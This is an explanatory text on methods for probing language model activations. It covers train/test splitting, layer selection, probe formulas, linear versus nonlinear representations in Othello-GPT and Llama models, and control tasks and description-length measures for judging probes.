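Acharya and colleagues ran into this problem with a pool of only about 100 words. With random splits, the probe named a word's most frequent letter with 100% accuracy. When no word appeared in both the training and the test data, accuracy fell to 35.8%, barely above the 30.9% for always giving the most common answer. The 35.8% was misleading too, because each probe had only about 26 words to learn from. With a vocabulary of 6,000 words and the same strict split, accuracy was 84.5%, against 25.6% for the most common answer, though the runs also differed in the number of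 examples and the layers tested. Even the strict split doesn't fully separate the training and test data, since two different words can end in the same token.

Other studies group their data in the same way. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* keeps all trials with the same passage together. *Shifting Mechanisms* uses 1,000 prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, because each prompt supplies 20 related examples.

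A random split can also lower the score. In Marks and Tegmark's data, a city's true statement may end up in the training set and its false one in the test set. A probe that has memorised the city will then tend to get the test statement wrong. Their main tests avoid this by training and testing on different datasets.

Researchers need separate data to choose which layer to probe. If they fit a probe at every layer and report the best test score, some of that score is luck. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in networks trained on recordings of electrical brain activity. Choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the reported peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the network's output when chosen by test score, but did worse when chosen on validation data.

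With plenty of data, a three-way split is enough: fit on the first part, choose the layer and other settings on the second, and report the score on the third. With little data, researchers use nested cross-validation, which works as follows:

1. Divide the data into, say, five groups and set one aside for testing.
2. Divide the other four groups again, fit probes at every layer on part of them, and score these probes on the rest.
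3. Choose the layer with the best average score, refit the probe on all four groups, and score it once on the group set aside.
4. Repeat this with each of the five groups as the test group, and average the five scores.

Nested cross-validation may choose a different layer in each round, so its result estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary cross-validation overstates performance more as researchers try more settings, and that the problem is worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds. Nesting removes this bias but makes the estimate more variable.

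In language models the exaggeration is often small. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) puts it at no more than 0.010, and Acharya and colleagues found between 0.001 and 0.019. Their method needed less computation but was not fully nested, because the probes that helped to choose the layer had seen some of the test data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports differences of +0.005 and −0.026 for two models, but this is weaker evidence because the ordinary run in that comparison used a fixed setting and so could gain little from a lucky choice.

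### Three formulas for the weights

Write a yes-or-no probe's weighted sum plus constant as *w*·*h* + *b*. The usual way to find the weights is regularised logistic regression. With *y* = 1 for positive examples and *y* = −1 for negative ones, it chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

average of log(1 + exp(−*y*(*w*·*h* + *b*))) + *λ*‖*w*‖²

The average runs over the training examples, and each term is small when the score has the correct sign and is far from zero. The penalty *λ*‖*w*‖² discourages the large weights required to fit chance patterns in the training data. The researcher chooses *λ*. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each probe and kept the one with the best validation AUROC.

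A simpler method uses the difference between the class means:

*w* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋

Here *μ*₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and *μ*₋ is the average activation of the negative examples. This method requires no tuning or search, so it takes little compute to run on every layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* therefore uses it to choose among 32 layers, with cross-validation on the training data that keeps paired examples together.

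The third method corrects this difference for the way the activations vary within each class:

*w* = (*Σ* + *εI*)⁻¹(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋)

*Σ* is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each example's class mean, so it measures how much each component varies and which components vary together. The small ridge term *εI* adds *ε* to each diagonal entry so that the inverse always exists. Without the ridge term, the method is linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936.

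A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose activations have two components, with positive examples at (3, 1) and (5, 3) and negative ones at (1, 1) and (3, 3). The class means are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so the mean difference is (2, 0), which gives the positive examples scores of 6 and 10 and the negative ones scores of 2 and 6. The positive example (3, 1) and the negative example (3, 3) get the same score, so no cut-off classifies all four correctly. The direction (1, −1) gives both positive examples a score of 2 and both negative ones a score of 0, so a cut-off of 1 separates them.

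The covariance correction leads to this direction. In each class, one example is the mean plus (1, 1) and the other is the mean minus (1, 1), so all four entries of *Σ* are 1. This matrix has no inverse, which is why the ridge term is necessary. With it, the corrected direction is proportional to

(1 + *ε*, −1)

The point (3, 1) now scores 2 + 3*ε* and (3, 3) scores 3*ε*, so the tie is gone. The direction tends to (1, −1) as *ε* shrinks towards zero, and turns back towards the mean difference as *ε* grows. Logistic regression behaves similarly on these points. Its direction tends to (1, −1) when the penalty is very small, because that direction leaves the widest gap between the classes, and to the mean difference when the penalty is very large.

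The mean difference isn't necessarily the worse method. Adding (2, 0) to either negative example gives one of the positive examples, so the mean difference describes exactly how the activation changes with the label. The points also vary along (1, 1) for an unrelated reason, and (1, −1) is useful for classification because projecting onto it removes that variation. Marks and Tegmark use the same kind of case to argue that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. They also prove that logistic regression and the corrected difference give the same direction on average if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

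The correction depends on the new data varying in the same way as the training data, so Marks and Tegmark applied it only when testing on the dataset they had trained on, and used the plain difference on other datasets. In their two larger models, the plain difference transferred to other datasets about as well as logistic regression, but it did worse in the smallest, LLaMA-2-7B. The plain difference is a good first choice when examples are few or when the researcher plans to change activations along the direction later. Logistic regression is safer for classifying more inputs of the same kind when there are enough examples.

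### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

Researchers can also fit a probe to the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct activations from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often describe a feature in words, such as "mentions of living rooms". A probe that uses only a few such features might therefore need less data and be less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns.

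Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no datasets. For each one, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these feature probes with logistic regression and four other methods, some of them nonlinear, that used the activations directly. For each dataset, they chose the direct method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, then repeated the selection with the feature probes included. The second selection imitates a researcher who has one more tool available but can't look at the test data.

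With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Feature probes didn't help with fewer examples or very unequal classes either. They also did no better than logistic regression in direct comparisons where the researchers flipped some of the labels or tested on inputs of a different kind. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it had responded to the English words.

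The study also shows how a weak comparison can make a method look better than it is. With last-token activations only, feature probes beat the competing methods on 2.2% of the datasets. On a subset of 60 datasets, the share rose to 19.6% when feature probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while the competing methods still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the competing methods could also combine information from all tokens.

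Sparse autoencoder features did help Kantamneni and colleagues find faults in the data. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one feature that responded mainly to full stops had an AUROC of 0.82, because ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end with one. Ordinary logistic regression revealed the same fault when they ran it over other text and looked at where it scored highest. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders are useless for other purposes, and better ones may change the result, but for now plain logistic regression is the baseline that a more elaborate probe has to beat.

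### Common mistakes

One mistake is to use too few examples for the number of activation components. A linear probe can nearly always fit any labels if there is at most one more example than there are components. Activations in Gemma-2-9B have 3,584 components, so 1,000 examples are too few to prevent this. The sign of this problem is a perfect training score with a much lower score on held-out data, often with weights that change a lot from one split to the next. A stronger penalty or fewer components can help. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, a probe restricted to three combinations of components beat full logistic regression with 200 labels or fewer, but full logistic regression did better with 500 or more.

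Unscaled components cause trouble because the penalty applies equally to all weights. Suppose someone measures the second component of the four-point example in units a hundred times larger, so that (3, 1) becomes (3, 0.01). The separating direction is then (1, −100). A weight of −100 incurs a very large penalty, so the probe relies on the first component instead, which can't separate the points. A sign of this mistake is that results change noticeably after standardising, which means subtracting each component's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation should come from the training data alone. *Shifting Mechanisms* and Acharya and colleagues both standardise before fitting.

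The third mistake is to report the best of many layers as if the researcher had chosen it in advance. Suppose 80 layers contain nothing about a property, and the test set has 100 examples, half of them positive. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would still reach about 62% accuracy on average. Real layers resemble their neighbours, which reduces this effect and makes a single high score between two ordinary ones suspicious. A drop on fresh data is clearer evidence that selection inflated the score. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* fitted 480 probes, one at each of 80 layers for each of six datasets. It used one test set to pick the best probe from each dataset, then validated those six separately. Selection inflates the scores on the first set, so only the later validation can show how well the six probes work.

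## Linear or nonlinear: how properties are laid out in activations

Suppose an activation has two components, *a* and *b*, and each is either 0 or 1. A linear probe can read either bit by putting all its weight on that component. But no linear probe can tell whether the two bits differ, a property called exclusive-or. The bits differ in (1, 0) and (0, 1) and agree in (0, 0) and (1, 1). A probe with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and constant *c* would therefore have to satisfy

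*w*₁ + *c* > 0 and *w*₂ + *c* > 0 (bits differ)

*c* < 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* < 0 (bits agree)

Adding the two conditions for differing bits makes *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* positive, and adding the two for agreeing bits makes it negative, so no linear probe can meet all four conditions. The best linear probe gets three of the four cases right, and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

The activation still determines the answer, since *a* + *b* − 2*ab* equals 1 when the bits *a* and *b* differ and 0 when they agree. If the activation had a third component equal to *ab*, a linear probe with weights 1, 1 and −2 would succeed. So whether a linear probe can read a property depends on which combinations the network has already computed.

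### Reading an Othello board from a list of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). The network can output the move E3, but it has no token for "the disc on E3 is white". Its training data didn't include the rules or any picture of the board.

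After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that opened with C5 still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for the best linear probe on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7%. Nonlinear probes can memorise more than linear ones, but their error on the untrained network never fell below 25%, so the hidden layer alone does not explain the improvement.

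The linear result is even weaker than it looks. About 53% of the squares were empty, and a linear probe can easily identify them because a disc never leaves the board. If the best linear probe got every empty square right, all its errors were on the other 47%, and it named the wrong colour for about 43% of the discs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used the board that the nonlinear probe could read. They picked one square and adjusted the activation at the latest move in small steps until the probe read a different state for that square. They did this at five successive layers, since later layers would otherwise pick up the original board from unchanged activations. Then they counted the errors in the network's top predictions, which were legal moves on the altered board that were missing and illegal moves that were included. The intervention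 reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Li and colleagues concluded that the network uses an essentially nonlinear representation of the board.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same network but replaced the black and white labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy. For black and white, linear probes reached about 75% in the same study, and nonlinear probes reached 98.7%.

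The exclusive-or example explains the difference. Black plays the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones, as long as nobody has to pass.

| Turn | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Mine | Black |
| Odd | Yours | White |
| Even | Mine | White |
| Even | Yours | Black |

Suppose one bit is 1 on odd turns and another is 1 when a disc is "mine". The disc is white exactly when the two bits differ. A linear probe can read whose disc it is, but it can't combine that with the turn to get the colour. So a linear probe trained and tested only on odd turns should read the colour very well, because on those turns "black" and "mine" are the same label.

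Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to change a square, which was to add a multiple of the linear probe's direction for the new state to the activation at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' method. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The network's own calculations also seem to separate the players, since some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

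The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes gets all the legal moves right at a layer before the probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that late in a game, when few squares are empty, the network may also use simpler rules. Changing the board representation in late positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network continues to use it at that stage.

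Li and colleagues' error rates were sound, but their conclusion about nonlinearity held only for the labels black and white. Nanda and colleagues warn that a coding that seems natural to a person may not suit the model. Their example is a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. This could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and storing squared distance is reasonable because Newton's law uses it.

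Later studies extended the result to other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh et al., 2023) found that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" work even on an Othello network with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and reported recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method.

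In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how much of the board one can predict without working out any flips. A baseline given who had placed each disc and when, but no access to the network, got 80% of squares right for black and white, while a linear probe on Othello-GPT got only 74%. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline got 81% and the probe 99%. An accuracy of about 75% for black and white is therefore no evidence that a linear probe can read the effects of flips, but the 99% for "mine" and "yours" is strong evidence.

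### Places and dates

The Othello labels are categories, but in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether linear probes can also read continuous quantities from language models trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of places, historical figures, works of entertainment and news events through the Llama-2 models and took the activation at the last token of each name. They then used these activations to predict latitude and longitude for places and dates for the other names, using ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For comparison, they also fitted probes with a hidden layer of 256 units.

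The table gives their R² on held-out names for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. The last column comes from Garg, who predicted the same quantities from short runs of letters in each name, without a language model.

| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Spelling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.61 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.46 |
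| Location of places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.33 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.60 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.16 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.45 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probes made almost no difference to their scores, so the linear probes missed little that this kind of nonlinear probe could find. The scores rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the location or date before giving the name hardly changed the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark.

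They raised an objection to their own result. The activation might contain nothing about latitude but have a separate yes-or-no direction for each country. A probe could then weight each direction by that country's latitude, such as 46 for "in France" and −25 for "in Australia". It would predict the right latitude for the middle of each country, but the latitudes would come from the probe's weights, since the model would represent only which country a place is in.

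To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without any places from one country and then predicted where that country's places were. For each place, they measured the error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the probe's training data. The probes put missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They did not rule out a set of broader membership features, such as "in Europe", which could produce a similar result.

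They also found single neurons that track place or time. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they fixed one such neuron at various values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written. Changing the value could change the decade the model predicted. This is evidence from three examples that the model uses that neuron, but it doesn't show that the model uses the whole map.

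Most of the worldwide result holds up against Garg's spelling baseline. Names contain clues to location, but the largest model's probe accounts for 77% of the variation that spelling leaves unexplained. For New York, however, where names in the dataset often contain a borough or a number, the largest model's score of 0.36 lies within the spelling baseline's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that sufficiently large models could form detailed maps of individual cities, since the largest model did best on New York, but their own test with whole boroughs held out had already given an error of 0.433, close to chance.

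### The linear representation hypothesis

It is hard to say how often properties are linearly decodable, because there is no natural list of properties to count and researchers tend to study ones they expect to find. Where they have compared linear and nonlinear probes, the linear probe has often done nearly as well, as with places and dates and with most of Conneau and colleagues' ten sentence tasks.

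The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write one version of it as

*h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

Suppose an activation is the sum of fixed vectors, one for each concept present in the input. If no concept's vector is a weighted sum of the others, then each concept has a direction *w* whose dot product with that concept's vector is 1 and with every other concept's vector is 0. A linear probe with weights *w* reads that concept perfectly. An activation with 4,096 components can have at most 4,096 such independent vectors. With more concepts than that, the vectors overlap and each reading picks up some interference from other concepts, though not much if only a few are present at a time.

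The hypothesis is stronger than the claim that a property can be decoded linearly. In the example with countries, a probe can predict latitude even though latitude has no vector of its own. The hypothesis also doesn't specify which concepts have vectors, so researchers could not have used it to work out that they should try "mine" instead of "black".

### An argument from architecture

Nanda and colleagues suggest that training produces such directions because they make features easy for neurons to pick out, since each neuron starts by computing a weighted sum. Saurez and colleagues argue that the transformer's design makes linear structure necessary. They call the output layer and the attention heads' transfers between tokens linear interfaces, because both multiply activations by a matrix.

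Their argument is about a feature that such an interface reads as the weighted sum *w*·*h*. If two contexts give the same value of *w*·*h*, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to *w*, which don't affect the reading. The part of the activation that affects the reading must therefore lie along the direction of *w*, which is the same in every context.

The proof is correct, but Saurez and colleagues apply the theorem only to features that a linear interface can decode. It describes what those features look like but doesn't show that any given property will be one of them, which is the point that most needs explaining. This gap is serious for an unstated property, because the output layer may never need to read that property. The multilayer perceptrons between attention steps can also compute nonlinear functions such as exclusive-or from the activation.

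Their experiment supports this more directly. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. In one run, the model answered about 95% of validation problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded. This fits the idea that a linear output layer pushes a model towards making its answers linearly readable, since without one the answers were only sometimes readable that way. However, the experiment tested only the answer that the model was trained to give.

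Saurez and colleagues contrast their view with that of Jiang and colleagues (2024), who attribute linear structure to training on next-token prediction with gradient descent. Both views could be right, since the architecture limits which solutions work and training selects one of them.

### Roles and fillers

A plain sum of concept vectors does not preserve order. If an activation is the sum of vectors for 2, 1 and 7, then the sequences "2, 1, 7" and "7, 1, 2" have the same activation. A separate vector for every combination of item and position would distinguish them, but for sentences the number of combinations becomes enormous and the relations between them are lost.

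Zhang and McCoy propose that networks bind each item (the filler) to its position (the role) with a tensor product, a table of the products of every component of the filler's vector with every component of the role's vector. In their proposal, the activation is a linear transformation of the sum of these tables.

A sequence of two items could use the role vectors (1, 0) for first place and (0, 1) for second. The table would then have the first item's vector as its left column and the second item's as its right. Swapping the items swaps the columns, so the table preserves their order. Multiplying the table by (1, 0) returns the left column, which identifies the first item. The same procedure works for any linearly independent role vectors, given suitable vectors to multiply by. Multiplication by a fixed vector is linear, so a linear probe can do it.

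This account lets researchers build a probe from the structure instead of training it on labels for one position. Zhang and McCoy fitted an encoder that reproduces a network's activations from known fillers and roles. To build a probe, they inverted the encoder's last linear step, multiplied by the vector for the desired role, and compared the result with the vectors of all possible fillers. They tried this on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". For language models, they used the activation at the full stop. The constructed probes for subject, verb and object were about as accurate as trained ones. This suggests that probes for subjects and objects, which researchers normally train separately, rely on the same underlying word vectors.

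The evidence comes from short inputs with a fixed structure, and Zhang and McCoy chose the roles by hand. In the language models, the encoder explained over 60% of the variation in activations, compared with over 90% in models built to produce sentence vectors. The account also does not fully fit some small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. In several of these, neither trained nor constructed probes could read every position well, though the networks still gave the right answers when the encoder's output replaced their activations. If the activations were exactly tensor products and the transformation were fully invertible, linear probes would have read every position, so at least one of these conditions fails in those networks.

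Even with a perfect role-filler structure, a linear probe can read only some properties. Each item adds its own table to the total, so any linear probe computes a score for the first item plus a score for the second. Such a sum can't be used to determine whether the two items are the same, for the same reason that it can't compute exclusive-or.

### Seven days in a circle

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and examined the activations at the day's name. In many layers, projecting these activations onto the two directions in which they varied most placed the seven days in order around a circle, and the twelve months also formed a circle. GPT-2 has such circles too but gets almost none of the calendar questions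 right, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

A circle is evidence against the idea that every feature is a single direction, but linear probes can still read it. Suppose the days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. A probe can recognise Monday by using Monday's position as its weights, because the weighted sum is then largest for Monday. The same works for the other days, so a linear probe with seven labels makes no errors. But if the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, a probe that predicts the number with one weighted sum reaches an R² of at most 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are adjacent on the circle but six apart in number. As in Othello, changing the labels makes the linear probe accurate. If it predicts the horizontal and vertical positions separately, R² is 1 for both.

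It's less clear whether points between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early or late time of day shifts the activation towards the previous or next day, as if the circle represented time continuously through the week. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. In prompts such as "It was {time} on {day}", 99.8% of the variation in activations between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, the hour shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts similar in size to those caused by the hour.

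Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation along the circle, halfway towards a neighbouring day, while the model predicted an hour. The prediction hardly changed. An equally large shift along a direction outside the circle's plane, which separates late from early hours, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When they moved the activation steadily around the whole circle at an early layer, the model's later activations and output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. For weekdays, this favours a probe with seven labels over one that predicts a continuous angle, since an angle between two days may not correspond to anything in the model. Whether the same is true of other curved arrangements remains to be tested.

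### What a failed linear probe shows

If a linear probe fails even with enough examples and a suitable layer and token, no weighted sum of the activation's values predicts the label well. Attention heads and output layers also read activations through weighted sums, apart from the rescaling that transformers do before each step, so they could not extract the label directly either, at least not as it was coded for the probe. A later layer could still compute the label with a nonlinear step.

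When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present, and the model may even use it. Othello-GPT used the board state even though linear probes for black and white failed. Nonlinear probes did much better, which was the clue that the information was there. If a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one, and also beats the same kind of nonlinear probe on an untrained network, that is a good reason to look for a better coding of the property.

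One way to look for a better coding of a property is to divide the examples by a second property and fit a separate linear probe to each group. If the probes work within their groups but point in different directions, as they should for black and white on odd and even turns, the label probably combines two simpler properties. For a quantity, it helps to try other codings, such as the square of a distance or a pair of coordinates for a position in a cycle. As with the choice of layer, the final score should come from test data that was not used to choose the coding.

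## Checking that the accuracy comes from the activations

A probe has its own weights, so it can learn things during fitting that the network never computed. Suppose a probe on a language model predicts each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, with 97% accuracy on new sentences. The model may have computed the part of speech and stored it in the activation. But the activation may also just identify the word, while the probe has learned from its training labels that "the" is a determiner and "pizza" is a noun. Testing on new sentences doesn't separate these two cases, because most of the words also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue more generally that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

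### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how well the same kind of probe learns labels that have nothing to do with language. They call this a control task. For parts of speech, it works as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Draw one of the 45 real tags at random for each word, with common tags coming up more often.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective everywhere.
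4. Fit a new probe to the same activations with these labels, and score it on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract this score from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

No pattern connects one word's random tag with another's, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words missing from the training data.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on the first layer of ELMo with 39,832 training sentences. They also tested a second task, finding the word that each word depends on. In its control task, each word randomly gets one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words with a weighted sum of products of their activations' components. The table gives accuracy in percent with the default settings.

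| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Word it depends on | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Word it depends on | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so it lets the probe memorise much more but barely helps with the actual task. The linear probe can also memorise a lot, as its 71.2% accuracy on the random tags shows. But it may have memorised far less on the real tags, where there was an easier pattern to learn.

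Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity for parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it slightly lowered selectivity here. The results for the second task are less clear, because probes with hidden layers stayed more accurate than the bilinear one in most settings. Hewitt and Liang accept that a nonlinear probe may be the better choice for that task.

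Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of the two kinds of probe on parts of speech. The probe with a hidden layer was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the dataset labels it as singular. They suspect, but did not test, that the probe combined two separate clues, the final *s* and the fact that the word is part of a name, into a distinction that ELMo itself had not made.

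### Two layers, two rankings

Results from the same linear probe differ on which layer of ELMo is better for parts of speech. The untrained network in this table has random weights but receives ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

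Accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the first layer, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, where a probe can more easily identify words and use them to guess the tag. The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore not reflect a better representation of parts of speech. By the same reasoning, the second layer may contain more information about parts of speech than its small lead over the untrained network suggests, because a probe on it can rely less on word identity.

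This is plausible, but the second layer has higher selectivity only because the random tags are harder to learn from it. The real tags are also slightly harder to learn from it. Selectivity helps show how a probe could have reached its score, but it doesn't rank layers by how well they represent a property.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another check is to keep the original labels, which a control task changes, and fit the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights. Alain and Bengio did this with a digit classifier, and Conneau and colleagues did it with sentence vectors. Zhang and Bowman found in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) that the result depends heavily on how much data the probe is trained on.

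They trained LSTM networks on several tasks, including predicting the next word, and fitted classifiers with one hidden layer to predict parts of speech. The table shows the accuracy for their language model with the most training data and for an untrained LSTM, each at its best layer above the word vectors. The last column shows the accuracy of always giving a word the tag it has most often in the classifier's training data.

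| Share of the classifier's training data | Language model | Untrained network | Most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.9 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |

With all the data, training the language model seems to add only three points of tagging accuracy, but with 1% of the data the difference is 20 points. An LSTM with random weights still mixes each word with its neighbours, so a classifier with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training classifiers to name a nearby word, out of about 1,000 candidates, from a single activation. The untrained network did better than all the trained ones, so the trained networks' better tagging can't come from preserving more information about neighbouring words.

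The 1% row alone would exaggerate the effect of training, because the untrained network does worse there than choosing the most common tag. It's best to report results for several amounts of data. The gap also depends on the task. For a finer set of 1,327 tags that describe how a word combines with others in its sentence, the language model beat the untrained network by almost eight points even with all the data.

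### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined a probe's accuracy and the effort it takes to reach that accuracy into one number. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both already had a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label would take −log₂ *p* bits. This is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct, and one bit when *p* is one half. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits it takes for him to get one.

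In the online version of the code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels that Bob has received so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain it on the larger set. The total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels of block *i* + 1 | their activations)

Here *t*₁ is the number of examples in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. Suppose there are eight examples with two possible labels. The first two labels take one bit each. If the probe then gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.8, they take 0.64 bits together, and if the retrained probe gives each of the last four a probability of 0.95, they take 0.30 bits together. The total is 2.94 bits, compared with 8 bits for a probe that never learns.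 If two probes reach the same final accuracy, the one that needs more examples to get there has a longer code because its early predictions are worse.

The other version, the variational code, includes the probe's weights in the message:

*L* = KL(*β* ‖ *α*) − E Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the weights. It measures how far their distribution after fitting, *β*, is from a distribution *α* that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. Weights that need little precision take fewer bits to describe. The second term is the number of bits needed to describe the labels *y* given the activations *h*, averaged over weights drawn from *β*.

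Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers. The table shows their results for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

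At the first layer, the two accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. For the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, so its selectivity is negative, but the real tags still have the shorter code. The variational code gave similar results, with 85 thousand bits for the real tags and 470 thousand for the random tags at the first layer. It also removes units that a probe doesn't need, which left a small probe for the real tags and a large one for the random tags. Across ten probe designs, the code lengths varied less than the accuracies, so researchers have less need to search for a design with good selectivity.

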